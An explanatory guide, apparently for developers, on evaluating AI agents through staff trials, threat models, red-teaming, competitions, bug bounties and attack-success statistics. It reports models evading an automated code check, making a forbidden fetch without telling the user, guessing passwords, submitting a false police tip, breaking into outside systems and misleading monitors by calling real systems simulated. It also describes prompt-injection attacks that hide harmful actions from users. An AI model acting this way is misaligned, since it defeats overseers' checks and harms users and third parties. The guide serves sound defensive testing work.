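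Strangers can also learn what staff know. Companies publish their refund policies, and a helpful agent may explain its rules to anyone who asks. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal knew less about Project Vend than Anthropic's staff did, but they still got every price cut to zero twice in three weeks.

The reply is therefore sound when the insiders' job is to attack the system, but weak when they are buying snacks. A developer who gives this reply should be able to say how many hours staff spent on attacks, what they stood to gain, and whether any of them had broken such a system before.

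### What staff find well

Ordinary mistakes happen without anyone trying to cause them, so staff run into them just by using the agent. Staff also discover which tools are missing, as when Project Vend's agent had no reliable way to see what its stock had cost. Before releasing Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic gave early versions to its staff and to selected outside users. Staff complained that the model made confident claims it could not support, sometimes using data it had invented, and then retracted them dramatically. It also kept rechecking answers it had already verified. Outside users also reported invented data and retractions, and said the model sometimes did less than they had asked.

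Complaints like these show that a problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Anthropic found that some of the feedback did not match its own measurements. It also had another of its models compare a draft of the system card with internal records. That review concluded that the section on pilot use understated the measured pattern of confident claims followed by retractions.

Monitoring of internal use found behaviour that had not been a major theme in anyone's feedback. In one case, an automated check on code changes wrongly blocked the model's work. The model ran its own copy of the check, narrowed down which part of its text triggered it, and looked for a way around it. Another time, the model fetched a web page with a command that its instructions forbade and did not tell the user. An early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back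 in by guessing common passwords. A list of test scenarios prepared beforehand might easily have missed all three, and finding such failures is one of the best reasons to run a trial.

These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). At a rate of one in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 completions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A small staff trial will find the common annoyances, but finding rare incidents takes a large trial with a person or program reading the logs.

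Unclear requests deserve more attention than they usually get. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with simulated tools, some set by well-meaning users and some by attackers. In one category, the user meant no harm but left out something important, such as by asking the agent to book tickets for "the product leads" without naming them. An agent could pass by asking for confirmation before acting on a guess. On average, the models acted safely in only 7.35% of these cases. The average was between 27% and 39% in each of the five adversarial categories.

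Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in about 96% of the adversarial cases but about 6% of the ambiguous ones. A developer who tested it only with attackers would have seen strong results and missed its poor performance in ambiguous cases.

Chen and colleagues designed every case to contain a trap, so the 7.35% does not estimate how often agents go wrong in an office. Scores for single models are also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed four of the 68 ambiguous cases in the main test, but six out of ten when the researchers reran a selection of them. The average over 13 models is more reliable, and it supports watching for this kind of failure in a trial. Colleagues send vague requests in the normal course of work, so nobody has to write them for the trial. But if those colleagues also built the agent, they may know what information it needs and phrase their requests better than customers will.

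Staff preferences can also mislead a developer, because an agent that stops to ask questions is tiresome to use, even though stopping to ask is often the right thing to do on an ambiguous task. In September 2026, Anthropic described choosing between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One had been trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for stopping. The other had not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. After a serious security incident involving the model, the company concluded that leaving out those tasks had been a mistake.

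### What overseers miss

The makers of an agent can step in only if they notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around limits on what they could fetch or read. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

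In one internal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which limited the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Internal tests are good at exposing this sort of gap in instructions, provided that somebody looks at the results.

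Another incident took longer to discover. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found out in August. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but the search had missed the set that contained this incident.

Automated monitors can also fail when a model's written reasoning misleads them. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

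These were mostly automated tests that nobody watched run by run, so they are weaker evidence about a single shop with a few attentive overseers. They more closely resemble a company-wide pilot with thousands of conversations a day. The pilot's developers can measure their own oversight by planting harmless violations and timing how long it takes anyone to report them. Without this measurement, "we saw no incidents" could mean that there were none or that nobody was looking where they happened.

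### When a model treats the trial as a test

A model may also behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines this gap as the difference in a behaviour on the same task between conditions the model recognises as a test and conditions continuous with real use. Researchers usually look for this recognition in the model's written reasoning. In one safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts contained a remark showing such recognition.

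The bias can go in either direction. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found signs of the first effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model careful, since the more obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked more like tests. In one episode, a model recognised the simulation and wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but it decided that passing the test probably meant carrying out the dangerous instruction, and did so. The Mythos 5 incident fits the opposite pattern, in which a model justifies harmful actions by calling a real system simulated.

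A model's reasoning may not reveal whether the possibility of a test influenced its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier evidence that what a model has learned about evaluations can make it behave more safely even when it never mentions being tested. Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity during the forbidden web fetch and found signs that the model was representing how a grader might view its actions, although no training was under way.

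Ordinary staff use gives the model fewer hints that it is in a test than benchmarks do, because the requests are real and the agent's actions have effects. Staged attacks lose some of this advantage. For example, a forged letter from a company that doesn't exist and instructions that mention a "pilot" are both hints of a test. A developer can estimate how much such hints matter by sending the same forbidden request in two settings, one with the hints and one copied as closely as possible from real customer records. If the agent refuses much more often with the hints, the refusal rate from the realistic setting is the better predictor of how it will treat the public.

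## Setting the threat model and choosing attackers

A trial with staff doesn't show how an agent would hold up against people determined to cheat it, so a developer who wants to know has to arrange attacks. The developer first needs to write a list of forbidden outcomes, which defines a successful attack, and a threat model, which describes the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Without both, nobody can tell whether "only 2% of attacks succeeded" refers to colleagues asking for a discount or to professional fraudsters.

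### Forbidden outcomes that a program can check

Suppose an online clothes shop has an agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200 a day per customer without a human's approval. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, always to the card that paid, and asks for a photo when a customer reports damage. The threat model should list specific results of a successful attack that would appear in the shop's records, because "nobody should be able to trick the agent" is too vague to test.

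| Forbidden outcome | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| A refund more than 30 days after delivery | The date of each refund against the delivery date |
| Refunds that add up to more than the customer paid | The total refunded on each order against the payment |
| A refund to a card that did not pay for the order | The card on each refund against the card on the order |
| More than $200 to one customer in a day without approval | Each customer's daily total against the log of approvals |
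| Another customer's address in a message | Outgoing messages, for invented addresses planted in the test database |

These checks examine the agent's actions, which can differ from its written reply. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents built with several common toolkits. Agents built with the OpenAI and Google toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused the request. A judge who read only the final reply would have recorded a successful defence.

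Disclosures are harder to check than payments. A search for planted addresses will miss one that the agent has reworded, so a language model may have to read the messages as well, with a person checking a sample of its classifications.

Some frauds leave no evidence that a program could find. If a customer claims that a coat arrived torn and sends a convincing photo of a different torn coat, an agent that pays has followed the shop's policy, and a human clerk would probably have paid too. The policy is at fault for the loss, not the agent. The list should contain only rules that the agent had the information to follow, such as "no damage refund without a photo". Otherwise the test will attribute to the agent losses that would have occurred even if it had followed every rule.

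Results for different attack outcomes should be reported separately. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Technical Blog* gives an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing the files succeeded much less often than average but would do far more damage than the email. The average also doesn't show that getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both serious and frequently successful.

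The checks need testing before anyone attacks. A batch of ordinary conversations should trigger none of them. An agent without the refund policy, like the one Nakash and colleagues used to find forbidden actions, should trigger the refund checks whenever a customer simply asks for a refund. If it doesn't, the scenario may be broken, and a clean result would not show that the agent resisted the attacks. Published tests can have such faults too. CAISI had to fix bugs in the standard scenarios of AgentDojo, a widely used open-source test from ETH Zurich, before relying on it.

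### Describing the adversary

The refund agent faces at least two kinds of attacker, and testing it against one kind provides little evidence of how it would handle the other. The entries below show how precise a threat model needs to be, though another shop would fill them in differently.

| | Dishonest customer | Outsider who plants text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A refund that the policy forbids | Refunds to their own card, or other customers' addresses |
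| Access | Chat, email, photos and their own orders | One field that the agent reads, such as a courier's delivery note |
| Knowledge | The published policy and whatever the agent reveals | The same, plus a guess at how the agent's tools work |
| Tries | 50 conversations from ten accounts | One text, which the agent may read in hundreds of conversations |
| Budget | 500 hours and a few genuine purchases | 500 hours and a rented language model to write variations |

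The budget is large for a $200 refund because a fraudster can reuse a successful method until the shop notices. If the fraudster values their time at $20 an hour, one refund justifies only ten hours of work, but 50 refunds bring in $10,000 and justify 500 hours. If the shop would notice after three refunds, the budget falls to 30 hours. Faster detection therefore makes the agent a less attractive target, and the threat model should use the shop's measured detection time if available.

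An attack that fails once may succeed on a later try, because a model can respond differently to the same input. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A developer who allows only one try per attack assumes that a real attacker would give up after one failure.

The attacker's knowledge is the hardest part of the threat model to set. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let attackers see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and told them exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would usually have to discover or guess these things, so the researchers treat their results as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The limit doesn't apply to a dishonest customer, who can reply to the agent's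 objections.

A good place to start is a threat model that is generous to attackers, such as one that lets them know the agent's instructions. If they still fail, the developer has learned a lot and doesn't need to settle how much a stranger would know. If they succeed, a second round with less information shows whether the attack depends on inside knowledge. The developer should fix the weakness either way, since instructions leak, but the second round helps estimate how soon a stranger would find it.

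The threat model should also state which safeguards are running. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally sit in front of their models, which made sense for comparing the models. The shop is deciding whether to release a whole product, so its final test needs the same safeguards, permissions and refund limits that will be in place for customers.

### What fixed attacks miss

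The attacker that needs the fewest resources is a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks that a tester replays against each new model. It requires little beyond computing time and gives comparable results across versions. But developers can train against known attacks, and real attackers can invent new ones.

CAISI tested existing and new attacks on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. That version resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks in a simulated office and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

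The agent was the same in both measurements. The red-teamers wrote their attack on one set of tasks and measured it on another, so they can rule out that it fitted only the examples it was written on. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings that they had not used for development. The reason for the jump is still relevant, although the model is long obsolete.

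Newer models show the same pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports two rounds of attacks on coding agents, both by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. For the second round, Gray Swan had trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, with no detectors for planted instructions running, Shade's success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Claude Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5.

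These rates are probably higher than an outside attacker would achieve, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios that Gray Swan used to score it. A separate safety classifier also sent some of Opus 5's requests to an older model, though Anthropic confirms that the stronger attacker beat Opus 5 itself as well. A reader who had seen only the 2.68% would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do.

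As Dziemian and colleagues summarise it, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

A static attack set is sometimes hard to recognise. In the browser tests in the same system card, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and none succeeded in 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on. But the attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on its newer models. The result therefore shows that those models and safeguards stop strong attacks written for an older model, but it doesn't show what the same professionals could do after a week with the new product.

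Developers also differ in how much they test. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 gives one figure for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors (links to outside services). The previous model scored 0.998. Such scores can show a decline between versions, but a buyer can't compare them with rates another developer measured using adaptive attackers.

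A static set of attacks is enough to check whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability, and to rule out a weak agent before anyone spends money on better attackers. If an agent passes, that is a reason to continue testing it.

### Automated attackers that adapt

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the system responds. An automated one does this in a loop. It proposes an attack, runs it against the agent in a simulated workplace, gets the result from a checking program, and revises the wording or the place where it hides the text. It can run overnight and record every failure.

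DTap is the most elaborate public platform of this kind. It has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 fields, including customer service, with working imitations of services such as Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Testers can reset any environment to an exact starting state and run many copies at once. The attacking program, DTap-Red, draws on more than 200 strategies. It can attack through the conversation, the data the agent reads, the descriptions of its tools, its "skills" (packaged instructions for particular jobs), or a combination of these.

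Building the platform took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in fees for running models. A small shop could not repeat that work, but the platform is open source, so the shop would mainly need to connect its agent, describe the agent's policy and pay for the runs.

Chen and colleagues also published a fixed benchmark of 3,876 attack tasks. The most robust agent, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of cases. Planted instructions succeeded most often against agents built with Google's toolkit (55.7%), and malicious users succeeded most often against an open-source agent called OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.6%). DTap-Red tuned these attacks on a stand-in agent, so replaying them on another agent is a static test. Running DTap-Red again on the shop's own agent would probably find more attacks that work.

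In these tests, agents acted on planted text more often in email, calendars and messaging than in payment and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious injections. This suggests that an attack on the refund agent is more likely to succeed through an email it reads before reaching the payment screen than through the payment screen itself.

Automated attackers search only within the strategies and scenarios they have, and Shade's second round shows how much their performance depends on training. They may also miss tricks that depend on the details of a particular business, such as a loophole between the returns policy and a holiday promotion. They are enough while developers are still changing the agent daily, and for an internal trial in which no real money is at risk. People should also attack the agent before customers use it.

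### Two public competitions

A public competition brings in people whom no developer would have thought to hire. Gray Swan has hosted the two best-documented ones for agents.

| | 2025 competition | Competition published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the main results |
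| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Ways in | Chat and planted text | Planted text only |
| A success required | A violation of the agent's policy | In most scenarios, a harmful action that the reply did not reveal |

The prize money came to a little under $3 per successful attack in 2025 and under $5 in 2026. This excludes hosting, model fees and judging, but it is still very cheap compared with specialists' time.

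The 2025 organisers sought four kinds of failure: leaks of private information, harmful goals that override the agent's rules, prohibited content and prohibited actions. An AI judge gave a quick verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time overall, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

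A refund is an action, so this is a strong reason for the clothes shop to test the delivery notes and emails that its agent reads. The comparison is imperfect because the two routes covered different mixes of failures. The result also doesn't hold for every agent. In DTap's tests, Claude Code, OpenClaw and agents built with OpenAI's toolkit were more vulnerable to malicious users than to planted text. A developer has to test both routes to learn which is worse for a particular agent.

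The 2026 competition concentrated on planted text and added the condition that the attack had to stay hidden. Users mostly read an agent's final reply rather than its log of actions, so an attacker gains a lot if the reply looks normal. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would miss the deadline because the summary gave no sign of a problem. In the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that sends a refund to a stranger's card and tells the customer that everything is in order.

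In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the reply for signs of the attack. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and the reply concealed the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed the attack in about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. If the outcome to prevent is the lost refund, whether or not the customer notices, the higher rates are the relevant ones.

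The fall from 27.1% in 2025 to single figures in 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the later tests used different scenarios, a different definition of success and a different way of counting, as well as newer models.

Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition, and its models were the most robust. Several other developers with models in the contest also helped write the paper. Gray Swan ran the contest, and participants did not know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism less likely. The organisers also found no clear relation between the number of people who attacked a model and how often those attacks succeeded.

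Attackers kept succeeding against each model at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes. Similarly, if attackers in a private test are still finding new attacks that work during the last week, the developer has not yet seen most of the agent's weaknesses.

A competition is enough to compare models before choosing one, and it is the best source of new attacks. Its results are less informative about a finished product, because participants attack simulated tools, pursue the prizes that are easiest to win and do not risk arrest.

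### Why attacks on the strongest model worked elsewhere

After the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. Only 44 of these had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Those 44 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the other models almost never worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, did.

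The researchers' explanation is that all these models learn to follow instructions in similar ways. A crude trick may exploit a gap that a stronger model's safety training has closed, but an attack that gets past strong safety training has to exploit a deeper weakness, which other models are likely to share.

That is plausible, but the choice of scenarios could also explain the result. Opus 4.5 gave way in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If those were simply the easiest, attacks from them would do well on any model, whatever they exploited. The weakest models also fell to about half of all the attacks in the collection, so a high rate against them is unremarkable. It is more telling that models which usually resisted still fell to at least 44% of this small group. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the effect comes from the attacks themselves.

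Under either explanation, the one-way pattern means it is better to develop attacks on the most robust model available and then try them on other models. Developing them on a cheap open model and then running them on the shop's expensive one would produce a reassuring result almost regardless of how secure the expensive model was. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern, and also that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, so an attack that succeeds against an older model from the same developer should be retested on the agent immediately.

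Attacks that transfer between models also make the models' failures less independent than they look. If a shop uses one model to serve customers and another to approve refunds, a single text may defeat both.

### Why a few participants mattered so much

Most successful attacks in the 2026 contest came from a small number of skilled people. The researchers grouped attacks that were nearly identical in wording and worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, using a single template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the next three groups also came from one person.

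Once someone has such a template, they can adapt it to a new target by changing a few words. A contest's result therefore depends heavily on whether the few people who can write one enter. Suppose five of the 464 participants could write a template like this. A team of 20 drawn at random from the participants would have about an 80% chance of including none of those five. An office of ordinary staff would be even less likely to include someone who could, since competition entrants have at least chosen to attack AI agents.

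The number of testers is a poor measure of how strong a red-teaming test is. It is more useful to know what the best three attackers had broken before and how long they spent on the agent.

Hiring professionals is the most direct way to get such people. A team might include someone with a strong record in these competitions and someone who has investigated refund fraud and knows which stories work on human clerks. They can sign a confidentiality agreement, study the real instructions and tools, and explain afterwards why an attack worked. Their attacks will be less varied, since a team of three will draw on only three people's habits. Such a team is enough for a limited preview in which the shop has capped its losses and can reverse a refund.

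### Live bug bounties

In a live bug bounty, outsiders earn money for breaking the current version of a system. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long bounty for Claude Sonnet 5, with expert red-teamers and 11 new scenarios. The June 2026 system card gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
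| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |
| Weakest model in the bounty | 14.29% |

The hunters did not know which model they were facing. Anthropic ran its own models without the extra protections in its products, while the others ran as their developers offer them, possibly with safeguards. If anything, that should have put Claude at a disadvantage. Still, the result comes from one week's work on 11 scenarios, in a bounty that Anthropic, a competitor of the other developers, helped to organise.

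Each hunter could submit only one successful attack per scenario for each model. The limit encourages hunters to look for new weaknesses, but it also stops a skilled attacker from reusing a reliable method, as a real thief would. The 0.19% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a known method would work, and it is not comparable with the rates from the competitions.

A larger bounty for another Anthropic model shows that a clean result can guarantee little. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 in an estimated 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one (a single method that works across many tasks). They averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably automated or small variations on each other.

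The US government later imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". A thousand hours of testing is serious by most companies' standards, but a popular product's users can together spend that much time on it in a few minutes.

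Newer competitions have continued to supply attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest with 28 scenarios. An attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the chance of success against the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun testing with classifiers that hand some requests to an older model, but found that this made little difference on the benchmark.

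Anthropic now leaves out of its comparison any model that the contestants attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models the contestants never saw. This makes the comparison fair, but every remaining figure comes from attacks written for other models. The bounty for Opus 5, which would have tested attacks written for that model, was still in preparation in July.

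A bounty's rewards should reflect what an attacker could earn. If a method is worth $10,000 to a fraudster and the shop offers $100 for it, the people most able to find it have little reason to report it. The shop also needs staff to confirm reports and make repairs, or the bounty will only produce a list of unfixed faults.

### Choosing an attacker for each stage

| Attacker | Main costs | Main blind spot | Enough for |
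|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Computing time | Anything new | Checking updates and rejecting weak agents |
| Automated adaptive attacker | Simulated tools, set-up and computing time | Tricks outside its strategies and scenarios | Development and internal trials |
| Hired professionals | Days or weeks of specialist pay | The habits of a small team | A limited preview with capped, reversible losses |
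| Public competition | Prizes, hosting and judging | The details of the real product | Comparing models and collecting new attacks |
| Live bug bounty | Prizes and staff to confirm reports | Attackers who keep their methods to themselves | A last check before general release, after the other tests |

The clothes shop can use published results to choose a model instead of running its own competition. While the agent is still changing, the shop can replay known attacks after every update and run an automated attacker against a copy of its refund system. Before the preview, it could pay two or three specialists to test the agent for a fortnight, giving them its instructions and letting them attack through delivery notes as well as chat. Before general release, it could open a bounty on the finished product, with test accounts and simulated cards so that participants can show a theft is possible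 without stealing anything.

The shop should add each successful new attack to the static set. If it then changes the agent to stop that attack, the same attackers should get another try, because the fix may have blocked only the wording they used.

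## Choosing a measure: averages, repeated attempts and worst cases

Each of these tests produces a log of attempts, marked as successes or failures, which the developer has to reduce to a few figures. The obvious one is the average, the share of attempts that succeeded, but two agents with the same average can face very different levels of danger.

Suppose testers attack two agents in the same 100 scenarios. Agent A gives way to 1% of attempts in every scenario. Agent B gives way every time in one scenario, a refund request about a lost parcel, and never in the other 99. Both average 1%. An attacker who knows about the lost parcel scenario will succeed against B on the first try, but would need 100 tries on average to succeed against A. An attacker who doesn't know about it can try each of B's scenarios once and will find the weak one. Repeating the attack helps more against A, which will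 have given way in about 63 scenarios after 100 tries at each, while B will still have given way in only one.

The shop could fix B by requiring a human signature on lost-parcel refunds, but A has no particular weakness to fix.

### Three rates

The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The scenario-level success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Success within k attempts is the probability that an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once.

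| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt-level rate | 1% | 1% |
| Scenario-level rate after 100 tries at each scenario | About 63% | 1% |
| Success within 10 tries at a scenario picked at random | 9.6% | 1% |
| Success on the first try at the weakest scenario | 1% | 100% |

A scenario-level rate means little unless the developer also gives the number of tries per scenario, because more tries can only raise it.

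The Opus 5 system card contains a real pair much like A and B. Anthropic gave the automated attacker Shade 200 tries at each scenario, with the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the agent was writing code and 0.54% when it was operating a computer through the screen. The coding successes, about 45 in 8,000 attempts, were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes in 2,800 attempts were in one of the 14 scenarios. The attempt-level rates alone would make the two products look equally exposed.

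### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, this gives 9.6% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

In practice nobody knows p. A tester runs a scenario n times and counts c successes. Putting c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average when n is small. A better estimate is

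1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With four runs, one success and k = 2, there are six possible pairs of runs, and three of them include the success, so the estimate is 50%. The simple formula with p = 25% gives 44%. Nakash and colleagues used this estimator for their airline and retail attacks, with four runs per request. It cannot go beyond the number of runs, so four runs give no direct estimate of what an attacker would achieve in 50.

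For ordinary work, the question is often whether the agent gets the job right every time. If c now counts the correct runs out of n, the estimated chance that k runs are all correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k). If c instead counts the attacks the agent resisted, the same formula estimates the chance that it resists all k attacks. One minus that value is the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts.

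*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Each model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, a Gemini model and OpenAI's Sol completed similar shares of the tasks at least once (76% and 80%), but Sol completed 32% of them all eight times and the Gemini model completed none that consistently. Either model might suit a bank that has a clerk check the agent's drafts, but a bank that wants the agent to work alone should look at the all-eight figure.

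### Why the simple formula overshoots

The formula works for a single scenario with a fixed p. Developers usually publish only an average over many scenarios, and putting that average into the formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts. Agent B is the extreme case. The attack always works in 1% of its scenarios and never works in the rest, so repeating it makes no difference. Putting its 1% average into the formula predicts that 100 tries will break 63% of the scenarios, but they break 1%.

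Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. The first few tries break the easy scenarios, and later tries go increasingly to the hard ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this on 159 harmful requests to several models and on mathematics problems. Results for each individual request followed the formula, but the average over all requests rose much more slowly because a small group of them had tiny chances of success. One small Llama model had no such group. Attackers broke it on every request within the allowed number of attempts, and its average rose much faster.

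For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Gray Swan measured how often attacks on agents succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts, using attacks from its 2025 contest that had worked on many models. The card has one chart for planted instructions alone and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, without specifying which set of attacks they cover. The table compares these and several other results with the formula.

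| Agent and attack | One try | Tries | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, attacks from the 2025 contest | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the same attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, planted instructions | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, planted instructions | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Shade's attacks on coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
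| GPT-4o, airline customer with a planner | 70.0% | 3 | 97% | 83.8% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate every time, and usually by more as the number of tries grows. For Opus 4.5, it is nearly right at ten tries but far too high at 100. The actual rate rose from 33.6% at ten tries to 63.0% at 100, which implies that each of those 90 further tries had, on average, only about a 0.65% chance of breaking a case that was still unbroken, compared with 4.7% on the first try.

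That is a reason not to extrapolate from the one-try average, though 63% is still a terrible result for Opus 4.5 if the agent handles money. A developer who knows only that average can use the formula as an upper bound for an attacker who keeps trying without learning anything, but has to run the extra tries to find the true figure.

The ceiling does not hold for attackers who learn, because their attempts are not independent and p is not fixed. An attacker might fail 20 times and then discover a method that always works. In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against several models climb more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good method and were reusing it. Replaying fixed attacks cannot show this kind of jump, no matter how many tries are included.

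The spread between scenarios can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to a model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. The average one-try success rate hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests spread over many more values. A model with no randomness gives the same reply whenever a request is repeated, but with more randomness, an attacker may succeed just by repeating the request. A test should therefore use the settings that customers will get.

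### Choosing k and finding the worst scenario

The threat model determines k. The clothes shop's dishonest customer has 50 conversations, so the shop should report the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 50 attempts, and run each scenario at least 50 times. For the outsider's planted delivery note, each time the agent reads the note counts as an attempt and requires nothing more from the attacker. If the note works on 0.5% of readings and the agent reads it 300 times, the chance of at least one stolen refund is 78%.

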